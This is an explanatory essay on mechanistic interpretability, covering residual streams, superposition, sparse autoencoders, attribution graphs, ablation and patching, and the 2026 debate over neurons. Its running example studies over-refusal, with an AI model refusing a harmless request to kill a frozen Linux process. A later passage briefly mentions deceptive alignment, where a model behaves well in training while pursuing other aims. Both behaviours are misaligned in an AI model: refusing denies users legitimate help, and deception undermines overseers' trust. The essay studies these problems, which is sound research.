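# Mechanistic interpretability as fine-grained explanation: what it can and cannot tell developers about a model's internals

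## What is a mechanistic explanation, and what is it finer than?

Mechanistic interpretability research explains what a neural network does by examining the computation inside it. Researchers try to turn the network's internal numbers into a description that a person can follow, much as an engineer might reconstruct a program's source code from its compiled version. *Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025) defines the field as "studying the inner computations of neural networks and translating them into human-understandable algorithms" and places it within explainable AI, the wider effort to account for what AI systems do. Much of the field's work now concerns large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude.

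Mechanistic interpretability exists because nobody writes down the rules that a language model follows. Developers choose an architecture, a body of text and a training procedure, and the procedure adjusts billions of numbers, a little at a time, until the model predicts text well. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, November 2026) observes that developers specify how a model learns but not what it learns. *Decomposing language models into understandable components* (Anthropic, 2023) notes that each unit of a network performs simple arithmetic, which researchers know exactly. They don't know why billions of these operations together produce the behavior they see.

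### One sentence through a language model

Suppose a user types "The author of the fourth Gospel is" and the model continues with "John". The model splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each token with a long list of numbers. These lists pass through a stack of layers, each with two main parts. Attention heads carry information from one position in the text to another, so the numbers at "is" come to reflect the earlier words "fourth" and "Gospel". A multilayer perceptron, or MLP, then works on each position separately. Barez and colleagues associate MLPs with transforming information and retrieving facts.

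Both parts add their results to the list that they receive. If we leave aside a rescaling step, the numbers at one position after 28 layers are

h₂₈ = h₀ + A₁ + M₁ + A₂ + M₂ + … + A₂₈ + M₂₈

where h₀ is the token's starting list, each A is what a layer's attention heads added and each M is what its MLP added. Researchers call this running total the residual stream. After the last layer, the model turns the total at the final position into a score for every possible next token, and "John" gets a high one. Because the total is a sum, a researcher can ask how much any one part contributed to that score.

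A model's weights are numbers set during training, and they stay the same whatever the user types. Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, has about eight billion of them. Activations are numbers that the model computes afresh for each input. A neuron is a single hidden unit of an MLP. It computes one activation for each token, multiplies it by a fixed list of weights and adds the result to the residual stream.

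*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) gives an example that fits the Gospel sentence. Neuron 2760 in layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct adds "John" when the prompt concerns the author of the fourth Gospel. Its activation is negative in such cases, so it adds the reverse of its fixed list. The same neuron adds "John" for a prompt about John the Ripper, a password-cracking tool. An automated description of the neuron, based on the inputs that activate it, does not mention John. The neuron looks muddled when described by those inputs but fairly simple when described by what it adds.

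Shone and Dunlap found that a researcher usually has to change many neurons before a model gets a fact wrong, so we shouldn't conclude that the model keeps its knowledge of the Gospel in neuron 2760. This is one reason researchers also work with larger units. A feature is a property of the input, or of the model's own processing, that the activations represent. "This text is about the Bible" might be a feature. A feature often takes the form of a direction, which is a pattern across many numbers. Models may store more features than they have dimensions, an idea known as superposition. A circuit is a set of connected components that carry out an identifiable computation. For the Gospel sentence, it might consist of the attention heads that bring "fourth" and "Gospel" to the final position, the neurons or features that respond to the combination, and the connections through which they raise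 the score of "John".

### What makes an explanation mechanistic

Barez and colleagues set two criteria. The analysis must examine the model's internals, such as its activations, components or weights, and not only its inputs and outputs. It must also make causal claims and test them by intervention, which means changing something inside the model and observing the effect on the output. For instance, a researcher could switch off neuron 2760 and check whether the score of "John" falls, replace an activation with its value on a different sentence (patching), or add a direction to the activations to push the model's behavior one way (steering).

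Kowalska and Kwaśnicka draw the line more broadly and include work that only observes a model, such as plotting weights or tracing activations without altering them. The stricter test seems more useful for developers, though. A model's activations can contain information that has no effect on what the model does next, and developers who want to change a behavior need to know which information affects it. Still, a successful intervention can be weak evidence. Barez and colleagues stress that changing a behavior by altering a model's internals is a much smaller achievement than identifying the mechanism that normally produces it.

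### Why did the model refuse?

Explanations of a model differ in how much detail they give, and the differences are easiest to see when the explanations address the same question. Suppose a chat model refuses to tell a user how to kill a frozen process on a Linux server, and we want to know why. The request is harmless, and researchers call this kind of mistake over-refusal or false refusal.

In a behavioral test, a developer sends the model more requests and counts the refusals. XSTest-Safe and OKTest provide harmless requests that resemble harmful ones for this purpose. The count depends on the grading rule. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) counts a reply that sounds helpful as a refusal if it withholds the core information or drifts into warnings about risk. The developer can also reword the request, replacing "kill" with "stop", and see whether the model now complies. These tests can show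 how often the model refuses harmless requests and that violent verbs make refusal more likely. They require only model runs and grading, with no access to the internals. But they don't show what connects the verb to the refusal, and they cover only the requests that somebody thought to try.

A developer can ask a model for its reasons for refusing with one more message. The refusal itself is often no help. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026), a study of how models word their refusals, includes 144 refusals by OpenAI's GPT-4o that gave no reason, and 72% of these were identical. Newer models more often give a rationale, but it can be plausible and wrong. Barez and colleagues point out that training rewards fluent and helpful text, not accurate self-description, so a model may produce the sort of reason that a person would give.

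Reasoning models write out their working before they answer. In *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025) studied four open reasoning models. When they held the written reasoning fixed, the model's decision to refuse or comply varied much less. In models trained to imitate a larger "teacher" model, small differences in the opening sentence of the reasoning could fully determine whether the model refused. The written reasoning is therefore part of what causes a refusal, but it is not a complete explanation, because something inside the model also caused it to write that opening sentence.

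**Input attribution** methods score each part of the input for its influence on the output. Some use gradients to calculate how much the score of a refusal would change if the numbers for a given token changed slightly. Others, such as LIME and SHAP, repeatedly alter or remove parts of the input and estimate each part's contribution from the results. For the Linux question, "kill" would probably score highest. Gradient methods need access to the weights but little computation, while the others need many runs of the model.

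These methods don't show what happens inside the model between the word and the refusal. The model may have represented the request as a threat of violence or as an attack on a computer system, or the word "kill" may feed a crude association with apology that involves no judgment about harm. All three could produce the same scores, but a developer would want to repair each one differently. The scores may also be unreliable. Barez and colleagues cite work showing that different attribution methods can give substantially different explanations of the same prediction, and that some are insensitive to the model's parameters. If a method highlights the same words whatever the weights are, it cannot explain what the model learned. Attribution is still useful for a first look because it shows a developer where in the prompt to start.

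**Probes and concepts.** A probe is a small classifier trained to read a property from the activations. A researcher might use a few hundred labeled examples to train one to detect whether the model represents a request as harmful. Training takes little compute, but it requires access to the activations and someone to label the examples. The probe's output describes the model's internal state, in this case whether the Linux question looks like a harmful request at a particular layer.

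Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces*, carried out an analysis of this kind and found that a single direction captured refusals of harmful requests, whatever the task. Refusals of harmless requests shared no such direction, but varied from task to task and sat within the model's ordinary representations of those tasks. Probes could tell the two kinds of refusal apart from the early layers on. The simplest explanation, that the model mistakes the Linux question for a dangerous one and then refuses it in the usual way, is therefore probably incomplete. Removing the general refusal direction fixes over-refusal only incidentally, and it disrupts the refusals that developers want to keep.

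Even the general refusal direction may not be a single direction, so a phrase like "the refusal feature" is best read as shorthand. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) studies eleven refusal directions in Google's Gemma-2-9B-IT. As steering along each one increased, the rates of refusal and over-refusal followed curves of a common shape, though some directions took effect at lower strengths than others.

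Probes can only test for properties that the researcher has named in advance. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) avoided this requirement in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* by training one language model to describe an activation in words and another to rebuild the activation from the description. The description is a readable sentence or two, which then needs checking by other means.

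A circuit would give the path from the word "kill" to the refusal: which attention heads carried the word to the end of the prompt, which features or neurons responded there, and which of them raised the score of "I'm sorry". Most current methods trace the computation behind a single token, which is a serious limit for long outputs. One token may be enough for refusals, though, because a chat model that does not reason in writing has to settle whether to refuse before it produces its first token, as Yamaguchi and colleagues note.

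Mechanistic explanations still take a lot of work. In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Leo Gao, an interpretability researcher at OpenAI, describes a well-known circuit from 2022 that explained how a small model picks the right name to complete a sentence. The circuit contained over two dozen attention heads of 64 channels each, or more than 1,500 channels in all, and the explanation did not cover the MLPs. Gao's team has since explained behaviors of similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons, and a person can often understand the result fully with a day's work. But these circuits come from new models that the team trained to be sparse, not from a model that anyone uses as an assistant.

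At the finest level, the explanation names the individual weights, the stored numbers that make the circuit behave as it does. For the Linux question, a developer might compare the model before and after safety training and look for neurons whose weights changed in a way that favors refusal. Shone and Dunlap similarly compare each neuron of a retrained model with its original in the companion piece, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), to find behaviors that someone deliberately trained in. Nobody can read eight billion weights one by one, so in practice developers need a coarser method to find which ones to examine.

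### From circuits to the split of 2026

Researchers were looking inside neural networks long before the field had a name. Geoffrey Hinton showed in 1986 that small networks learn units with recognizable meanings, and in the late 2010s language-processing researchers trained many probes for grammar and sentence structure. The current program dates from 2020, when Chris Olah, later a co-founder of Anthropic, and colleagues proposed that networks consist of understandable features joined into circuits. They mainly studied InceptionV1, an image classifier. In such models they could trace how curve-detecting neurons fed into neurons for more complex shapes.

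Other neurons were harder to explain. The most famous responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Superposition became the leading explanation for such cases, and in October 2023 Anthropic's *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) concluded that the neuron is not "a natural unit for human understanding". Researchers turned to sparse autoencoders, separate networks that rewrite a model's activations as a sum of a few features from a long learned list. By mid-2024 they were extracting millions of features from models with billions of weights.

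In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) announced that Google DeepMind's team had given up the goal of complete reverse-engineering. The team had spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders and judged in hindsight that it had wrongly measured progress by how well the autoencoders reproduced activations instead of whether they helped with particular tasks. It now picks concrete safety problems and uses whatever method works. Gao, by contrast, argues that full understanding is still worth pursuing because fixes that nobody understands can stop working without warning.

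The dispute was still open in late 2026, and the evidence was mixed. Several groups reported that neurons are easier to interpret than the field had believed. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that neurons describe a model's computation as sparsely as sparse autoencoders do. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) found that short descriptions can capture what neurons do. Shone and Dunlap calculated that a neuron adds two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of cases. Nick Cammarata, who worked on the original circuits research, now argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field misread its early evidence. He reports that InceptionV1's last layer had almost no interpretable neurons, but that after ordinary improvements to the architecture, 99–100% of them are easy to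 interpret. If this holds for language models too, complete understanding is closer than it seemed in 2025.

Anthropic's interpretability team nevertheless turned from full reverse-engineering towards work likely to affect safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, as Lindsey (2026) wrote on December 3 in *Interpretability team priorities update*. One reason was that newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so developers can learn less from reading what they write.

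## How do researchers turn weights and activations into an explanation?

Researchers usually build a mechanistic explanation in four steps. First, they choose the units in which to describe the computation, such as neurons or features. This is the most disputed step. Second, they describe what each unit responds to and what it does. Third, they trace which units influence which others on the way to the output. Fourth, they change some of the units and check whether the output changes as the explanation predicts. If it doesn't, they often return to an earlier step, because they may have chosen poor units, described them badly or missed a connection.

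### Superposition

Neurons are the obvious units of explanation because every model already has them. But many neurons respond to inputs that seem unrelated, which researchers call polysemanticity. Superposition, in which a model represents more features than it has dimensions, would explain this. The features would have to overlap, so a single neuron would take part in several of them.

The smallest useful example has three features and two dimensions. Suppose a tiny model has only two numbers in which to record whether a text concerns the Bible, whether it concerns computers and whether it is in French. Three directions in a plane can't all be perpendicular to one another, but the model can space them evenly, 120 degrees apart:

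d₁ = (1, 0),  d₂ = (−1/2, √3/2),  d₃ = (−1/2, −√3/2)

The model records a feature by adding that feature's direction to its activations. It reads a feature by taking the dot product of the activations with the feature's direction, multiplying the matching entries and adding the results. The dot product of each direction with itself is 1, and with either of the other two it is cos 120°, or −0.5.

For an English text about the Bible, the activations are d₁, and the three readings are 1, −0.5 and −0.5. A ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero, turns these into 1, 0 and 0, which are the correct values even though the model stores three features in two dimensions. For an English text about Bible software, the activations are d₁ + d₂, and the readings are 0.5, 0.5 and −1, which the ReLU turns into 0.5, 0.5 and 0. The right two features are present, but each at half its proper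 strength. For a French text about Bible software, the three directions cancel, so the activations are the same as for a text with none of the features.

Superposition therefore works well when features rarely occur together. If each of the three appears in 1% of texts, independently of the others, then about 3% of texts contain at least one of them, and only about 1% of those contain two or more. Extra dimensions also help. The residual stream of Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096 dimensions, and two random directions in a space that large typically have a dot product of about 1/64, so a model can fit far more than 4,096 nearly perpendicular directions. But the small overlaps add up. With 100 features active at once, the typical interference on any one reading is about 0.16.

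The example also shows how single neurons could mislead. All three features change the first of the two numbers, so a researcher who looked only at that number would see it respond to the Bible, computers and French. That mixed response doesn't prove superposition, because two features could lie along the two diagonals of the plane, which are perpendicular, so they don't interfere, and each number would still respond to both.

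### Sparse autoencoders and transcoders

If features are overlapping directions, researchers need a way to find the directions. A sparse autoencoder learns them from a large collection of the model's activations. Its encoder turns a list of activations x into a much longer list of feature strengths f, and its decoder uses those strengths to rebuild the activations:

f = ReLU(W_enc(x − b_dec) + b_enc)

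x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

Each row of W_enc is a direction to look for, and each column of W_dec is the direction that a feature contributes to the reconstruction x̂. The b terms are constants that the autoencoder also learns. Training adjusts all of these to reduce the loss

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a sparsity penalty, which grows with the total strength of the active features and so pushes most of them to zero. λ sets how much sparsity matters relative to accuracy. Researchers also fix the length of each column of W_dec, since otherwise training could lower the penalty without making the features sparser, by shrinking the strengths and lengthening the columns to compensate. Neuroscientists used the same basic idea of reconstruction with a sparsity penalty in the 1990s to model cells in the visual cortex.

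*Towards Monosemanticity* made the case for this approach with a one-layer model of 512 neurons. The largest autoencoder learned more than 131,000 features from their activations. A rater scored how well a simple hypothesis explained each neuron or feature, on a scale up to 14. The median score was 12 for features and 0 for neurons.

However, the sparsity penalty can distort the result. In the three-feature example, the activations for a text about Bible software are d₁ + d₂. An autoencoder could rebuild them with the Bible feature and the computer feature, each at strength 1, for a penalty of 2λ. But because d₁ + d₂ has length 1, an autoencoder with room for a fourth feature could learn "Bible software" as a separate direction, for a penalty of only λ. The fourth feature would be sparse and readable, even though the model never used it. Barez and colleagues list related problems in real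 autoencoders: features that split or absorb one another, duplicates, "dead" features that never activate, and features that differ from one training run to the next. Some newer designs drop the penalty and instead keep a fixed number of the strongest features for each token, but this doesn't remove the incentive to merge features that often appear together.

A sparse autoencoder also describes only the state of the model at one point. It doesn't explain how an MLP got from its input to its output. For that, researchers train a transcoder, which has the same structure but a different target. It receives the MLP's input x and tries to reproduce the MLP's output:

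L = ‖MLP(x) − (W_dec f + b_dec)‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ

A transcoder feature reads from one direction and writes to another, much as a neuron does. A researcher can replace the MLP with the transcoder and follow the computation through a few active features instead of thousands of neurons. In a cross-layer transcoder, a feature reads from one layer and can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later layers. This shortens the explanation when a model carries the same feature forward through many layers.

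### Units made of weights

Sparse autoencoders and transcoders learn from activations, so what they find depends on the texts that researchers run through the model. Parameter decomposition starts from the weights. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, split each weight matrix W into a sum of simple pieces:

W = u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + … + u_C v_Cᵀ

Each piece reads a single direction v and writes a single direction u. Many such sums give the same W, so the method looks for one in which each input needs as few pieces as possible. A small extra network estimates each piece's importance on a given input as a number g between 0 and 1. Training then multiplies every piece by a random number between g and 1 and penalizes any change in the model's output, while a further penalty keeps g low. If a piece has g = 0, the random number can be anything from 0 to 1, so the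 output has to stay the same whether the piece is fully on, fully off or somewhere in between. This is a demanding test of whether the piece is irrelevant. We would expect a piece that helps to close Python brackets to pass it on the Gospel sentence.

Bushnaq and colleagues tested the method on toy models small enough that the right answer was known in advance. It replaced an earlier method, by some of the same authors, that needed more computation and was more sensitive to its settings. Goodfire, an interpretability company, has since applied a successor called VPD to a language model. *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons* (Linsefors, 2026) points out that VPD found fewer active pieces in the MLPs than the MLPs have neurons. If MLPs contained many more mechanisms than neurons, we would expect more active pieces than neurons.

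Researchers can also train a model to have fewer connections, which leaves less to untangle. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) set all but the largest weights to zero after each training step. In their sparsest models only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero, so each neuron could connect to only a few others. To explain how a model did a task, they removed as many units as they could without ruining its performance, replacing each removed unit with its average activation.

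One of the tasks was to close a Python string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit for this is small enough to describe in full, and a reader can check the description against individual weights. One neuron in the first MLP responds to both kinds of quotation mark. A second activates positively for double quotes and negatively for single quotes. In a much later layer, an attention head uses the first neuron's output to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's output to the end of the text, where it raises the score of the matching mark.

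Circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller than circuits in ordinary models with a similar ability to predict text. But Gao and colleagues estimated that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times more computation than ordinary models of comparable ability. No developer would use that much extra computation to train a leading chat model, so the method is more useful for learning what clean mechanisms look like than for explaining a product.

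### Describing what a unit does

Once researchers have chosen their units, they usually work out what each one does by collecting the passages that activate it most strongly and asking a language model what those passages have in common. It is easy to invent a plausible label for a small set of passages, so researchers then need to check that the label predicts something new.

Tigges and colleagues put their descriptions of neurons in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open model from Alibaba, through several such tests. A judge model that saw only a neuron's description could predict with 95% accuracy whether the neuron would fire in a passage. This test was fairly easy because the comparison passages were random text, which seldom mentions anything close to a neuron's subject. In a harder test, the judge estimated the neuron's activation token by token where it fired strongly. Replacing the real activations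 with these estimates undid 73% of the recoverable damage from switching the neuron off. Agents could also use a description to write text that made a neuron fire more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

These tests mostly concern what makes a neuron fire. The "John" neuron from the previous section shows that this can be a poor guide to what the neuron adds. In many current models, including Llama and Qwen, a neuron computes its activation from two readings of its input x:

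a = SiLU(g · x) × (u · x)

The SiLU function is close to zero when its input is very negative and close to the input itself when it is large and positive. The first reading therefore acts as a gate that controls whether the neuron fires, and the second sets the strength and sign of its activation. The neuron then adds a·w to the residual stream, where w is its fixed list of weights. Because the sign matters, researchers often describe a neuron's positive and negative activations, or poles, separately.

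Shone and Dunlap used the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, to put w into words. A Jacobian is a table of how much each later number in a network would change if each earlier number changed slightly. The J-lens averages these tables over many positions to get one map for each layer. Applying the map to a neuron's w gives a list of tokens that the neuron makes more likely. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, explain that some positions contribute very noisy tables that spoil the average. Their revised version sorts activations into clusters, computes a separate table for each cluster and learns how to weight the tables. In practice, this mostly means discarding the clusters that give poor readings. They found that the revised version picked up the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably than the original.

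### Connecting the units

Because each unit adds its output to the residual stream, a researcher can calculate how much one unit contributes to the input of a later one. If unit i has activation aᵢ and writes the direction wᵢ, and unit j reads the direction rⱼ, then the direct contribution is

cᵢⱼ = aᵢ (wᵢ · rⱼ)

The dot product depends only on the weights, but the activation varies with the input, so a connection may matter for one prompt and contribute nothing to another.

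An attribution graph maps such contributions for a single prompt. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) describe the method in *Circuit Tracing*. They run the prompt through the model and record which features are active in a cross-layer transcoder that stands in for the MLPs. They then freeze the attention patterns and the rescaling between layers at their values on this prompt. With these fixed, the influence of one feature on the input of another is a sum of products like the one above, including those for paths through attention heads. Transcoders never reproduce the MLPs exactly, so they add "error nodes" to represent the difference. Finally, they work back from the output, remove the nodes and connections that contribute little, and group similar features by hand.

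Anthropic researchers applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku with a prompt that asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas. In the graph, features for Dallas fed into features for Texas, and features that responded to the word "capital" fed into features that promote the names of capitals. Both routes raised the score of "Austin". The graph also had a more direct connection from Dallas to Austin, so the model seems to have combined two-step reasoning with a shortcut.

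Freezing the attention heads simplifies the arithmetic, but the resulting graph can show that a head carried "Texas" to the end of the prompt without showing why the head attended to "Texas". In *Tracing Feature Circuits*, nuppal (2026) tries to fill this gap in GPT-2, a small model from 2019, by training transcoders for attention as well as for the MLPs. Where a head attends depends on how a "query" from the current position compares with a "key" from each earlier position. The transcoders reconstruct both from about 10 to 20 active features per token, so a graph could show which query and key features made the head attend to a given position.

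Researchers can also build circuits from neurons without training a transcoder. Arora and colleagues used gradients to estimate each neuron's contribution to the output and kept those that contributed most. On a standard test of subject-verb agreement, about a hundred MLP neurons were enough to control the model's answer. They also found small groups of neurons for the intermediate steps of a city-to-state-to-capital problem like the one about Dallas.

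### Intervening

Up to this point the explanation is a hypothesis about causes. To test it, researchers change a unit's activation and let the rest of the model run as usual. They measure the result with a single number, often the difference between the scores of two possible next tokens. For the prompt x = "The author of the fourth Gospel is", s(x) could be the score of "John" minus the score of "Matthew".

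Ablation removes a unit's normal contribution. The effect of ablating unit i is

ablation effect = s(x) − s(x; aᵢ ← c)

where the arrow means "replace the activation with c". The simplest choice for c is zero. Many researchers prefer the unit's average activation over many texts, because zero may be an unusual value for that unit and could disrupt the model for reasons that have nothing to do with the Gospel.

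Activation patching uses two prompts that differ only in the respect under study. Let x′ be "The author of the first Gospel is". The researcher runs both prompts, copies unit i's activation from x into the run on x′, and calculates how far the output moves from one answer towards the other:

patching effect = [s(x′; aᵢ ← aᵢ(x)) − s(x′)] / [s(x) − s(x′)]

A result of 0 means the copied activation changed nothing, and a result of 1 means it restored the whole difference. Suppose "John" leads by 4 on the original prompt and trails by 3 on the altered one. If copying the activation brings "John" to a lead of 0.5, the effect is (0.5 + 3) / (4 + 3), or one half. The two prompts should split into the same number of tokens, so each position in one has a counterpart in the other.

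Testing millions of units one at a time would take too long, so researchers often estimate every unit's effect at once. They multiply the difference between the two activations by the gradient of s, the rate at which s changes as the activation changes. They then directly test the units with the largest estimated effects.

Ablation and patching can give different results. If either of two neurons can supply "John" on its own, ablating one has no effect because the other takes over, and a researcher might conclude that neither matters. But patching either one into the altered prompt has a large effect. This kind of redundancy may be why researchers usually have to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong. They therefore often ablate whole groups of units and look for units that begin to contribute only after others have been ablated.

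Researchers can test an attribution graph in the same way. In the Dallas case, they suppressed the Texas features and activated California features in their place, and the model answered "Sacramento". This is strong evidence that the Texas features carried the intermediate step, but weaker evidence that the rest of the graph is faithful.

### The dispute over neurons

Researchers adopted sparse autoencoders because they thought that neurons were poor units, a premise that several groups challenged in the autumn of 2026.

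Cammarata disputes the original evidence for superposition. In 2019 he and Chris Olah found a car feature in InceptionV1 whose connections spread out into a set of unrelated dog neurons. They took this to mean that the network was storing the car feature in the dog neurons so that later neurons could recover it. Cammarata now reports that no later neuron uses that combination, and he knows of no other published circuit with the same pattern. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarized an article in MIT Technology Review, he also now thinks that the neuron that responded to cat faces and the fronts of cars was responding to a V shape they share.

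Cammarata thinks most mixed neurons grow outwards from a single concept during training. One neuron that responded to the letters "iy" came to respond to "diy" and then to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the end result might call these inputs unrelated. He also trained versions of InceptionV1 across a 300-fold range of sizes. Superposition predicts that smaller networks should pack more unrelated concepts into each neuron. Instead, the neurons in his smaller networks covered broader concepts, such as all cars, where a larger network had separate neurons for particular kinds of car. This seems to me the best part of his argument, because the two explanations predict different results.

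The evidence for language models is more preliminary. In audits of Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neuron poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% remain unexplained. A project he started at OpenAI in 2023 had found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable, even by its most generous measure. Some of this difference comes from better tools and newer models, but some depends on how one counts jobs. A neuron that responds to the Titanic also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines, and researchers can reasonably disagree about whether that is one job. Cammarata acknowledges this and warns against relying on the exact number. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind thinks Cammarata's claim uses the word "readable" too loosely, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI* (2026).

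Tigges and colleagues tried to make the case less dependent on judgment. In each layer of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, they kept only the strongest 7.8% of the neuron activations they were studying and set the rest to zero. The model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts text, rose by 2.9%. Most of a neuron's influence came from its extreme activations, above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd, and these were also the easiest to describe. Most neurons had a single role, or one role that mattered far more than the others. They found exceptions, including a Colorado neuron with a rare second role involving tornadoes, and they accept that some neurons are truly polysemantic.

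Shone and Dunlap addressed two further objections to explaining models in terms of neurons. They found that neurons' outputs kept roughly the same meaning when moved to most other layers. Earlier work had suggested that the meaning of a direction changes from layer to layer, which would make it hard to relate neurons to one another. They also found that the neurons involved in a fact generally represent concepts related to it. Other researchers had worried that models spread each fact over too many neurons for anyone to follow. Shone and Dunlap agree that facts are spread out, but their result suggests that a researcher who inspected those neurons would see a long but sensible set of concepts.

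The most direct reply so far concerns how long. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, applied Goodfire's ablation test to 23 open models with between 270 million and 35 billion parameters. They fixed the permitted rise in loss at 2.9% and counted how many neurons each model had to keep. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Google's Gemma 3 family, for example, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%. But larger models have so many more neurons that the number needed for each token still rose in all four families of ordinary, "dense" models:

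| Model family | Sizes compared | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5-fold |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1-fold |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3-fold |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4-fold |

The choice of model also made Goodfire's result look better. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B is a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router sends each token to a few of many small MLPs, and a "shared expert" also processes every token. Goodfire left the shared expert untouched. When inneratom-ai included it in the count, the model kept about 18% of its active neurons under Goodfire's rule. The share needed fell to 12% when inneratom-ai ranked all the neurons together. In two other mixture-of-experts models, much of the neurons' apparent selectivity came from the router, which had already sorted the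 tokens into similar groups. Inneratom-ai hasn't run that check on Goodfire's model, where the choice of expert depends much less on what the token is, so the finding may not apply there.

Linsefors offers a way to accept much of Goodfire's evidence and still believe in superposition. She expects something like superposition in the residual stream, where all layers share the same limited space, but not in the MLP neurons, where interference would create too much noise and error correction probably wouldn't be worthwhile. If she is right, researchers could use neurons to describe what an MLP does but would still need learned directions to describe what the residual stream contains. The neuron results don't rule this out, because all three groups mainly tested neurons.

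Other researchers doubt that the findings change much. *Media Monitor* reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University considers Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch, and that Nanda finds the work interesting but doesn't think it significantly changes the big picture. It also cites Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, who estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's internals. testingthewaters (2026) writes in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* that outsiders cannot know whether the techniques apply to leading companies' models with unpublished architectures, but expects at least some of the work to transfer.

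The hardest problem for the neuron approach is probably getting from descriptions of individual neurons to an explanation of what they do together. Cammarata acknowledges that how much combinations of neurons matter is still an open question. Even if every neuron in the largest Gemma 3 model had a perfect one-line description, a person would need about 800 hours to read the 286,000 descriptions needed for a single token, at ten seconds each. Those neurons cover everything the model needs to predict ordinary text. A circuit for one narrow behavior can be much smaller, such as the hundred or so neurons for subject-verb agreement. It is much less clear that a hundred neurons will also be enough to explain a decision to deceive a user or to refuse a harmless request about a Linux server.

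## How do explanations of internals and of behaviour fit together?

Two networks can give the same answer to every question and still compute it differently. Two very small networks are enough to show this. Both take two numbers and return the distance between them, |x₁ − x₂|:

A = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂ − x₁)

B = 2 ReLU(x₁ − x₂) − x₁ + x₂

Network A has two hidden units, u = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and v = ReLU(x₂ − x₁). At least one of them is always zero, so their sum, which the network outputs, is the distance between x₁ and x₂. Network B has only u, the amount by which x₁ exceeds x₂. It computes x₂ − x₁ and adds 2u, which corrects the sign when x₁ is larger.

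| On the input (3, 1) | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| Output | 2 | 2 |
| Gradient for x₁ and x₂ | (1, −1) | (1, −1) |
| Output after setting u to zero | 0 | −2 |

No behavioral test can distinguish A from B, because their outputs agree on every input. Input attribution can't either, because the networks' gradients agree wherever they exist, and methods such as LIME and SHAP use only the outputs. But setting u to zero makes A output zero and B output a negative distance. That difference matters to a developer who wants to alter one of the networks, but not to somebody who only uses them.

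Suppose a bad update to network A deletes v by setting its outgoing weight to zero. Every test in which x₁ is at least as large as x₂ still passes, because v is zero on those inputs with or without the update. Recording activations during those tests wouldn't reveal the fault either, for the same reason. A developer who reads the weights can see that no remaining unit handles inputs where x₂ is larger, and can confirm this with the input (1, 3), where the damaged network returns 0 instead of 2. Tests that also covered such inputs would reveal the fault without anyone looking inside the network.

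In a network this small, either approach takes little work. A language model has too many possible inputs to test and too many weights to read, so developers usually need some of both. Barez and colleagues treat the two kinds of evidence as complementary. They argue that behavioral safety measures are not robust to failures such as deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well during training while pursuing other aims. They also say it isn't clear that current mechanistic methods can deal with such failures.

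### Marr's three levels

In 1982 the vision scientist David Marr proposed describing any information-processing system at three levels. The computational level covers what the system computes and why. The algorithmic level covers the representations and steps it uses to turn inputs into outputs. The implementation level covers the physical machinery that carries out those steps. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026), a framework for assessing AI consciousness, illustrates the implementation level with three ways to carry out sorting: Python code on a MacBook, C++ on a PC, or a person with a stack of index cards.

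Networks A and B match at the computational level but differ at the algorithmic level. Behavioral tests mainly provide evidence about what a model computes, while mechanistic interpretability research mostly studies how the model computes it. None of the three levels covers why training produced these weights rather than others. That question calls for explanations based on training data.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, point out that researchers already know essentially everything there is to know formally about the implementation level, because they have every weight and can reproduce every multiplication. A physicist in the same position would know every particle in the universe and be able to move each one at will. Researchers still lack an account of the algorithm, so the explanation closest to the hardware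 is not necessarily the best one. A printout of all eight billion weights of Llama-3.1-8B, for example, would describe the model in extreme detail but explain almost nothing.

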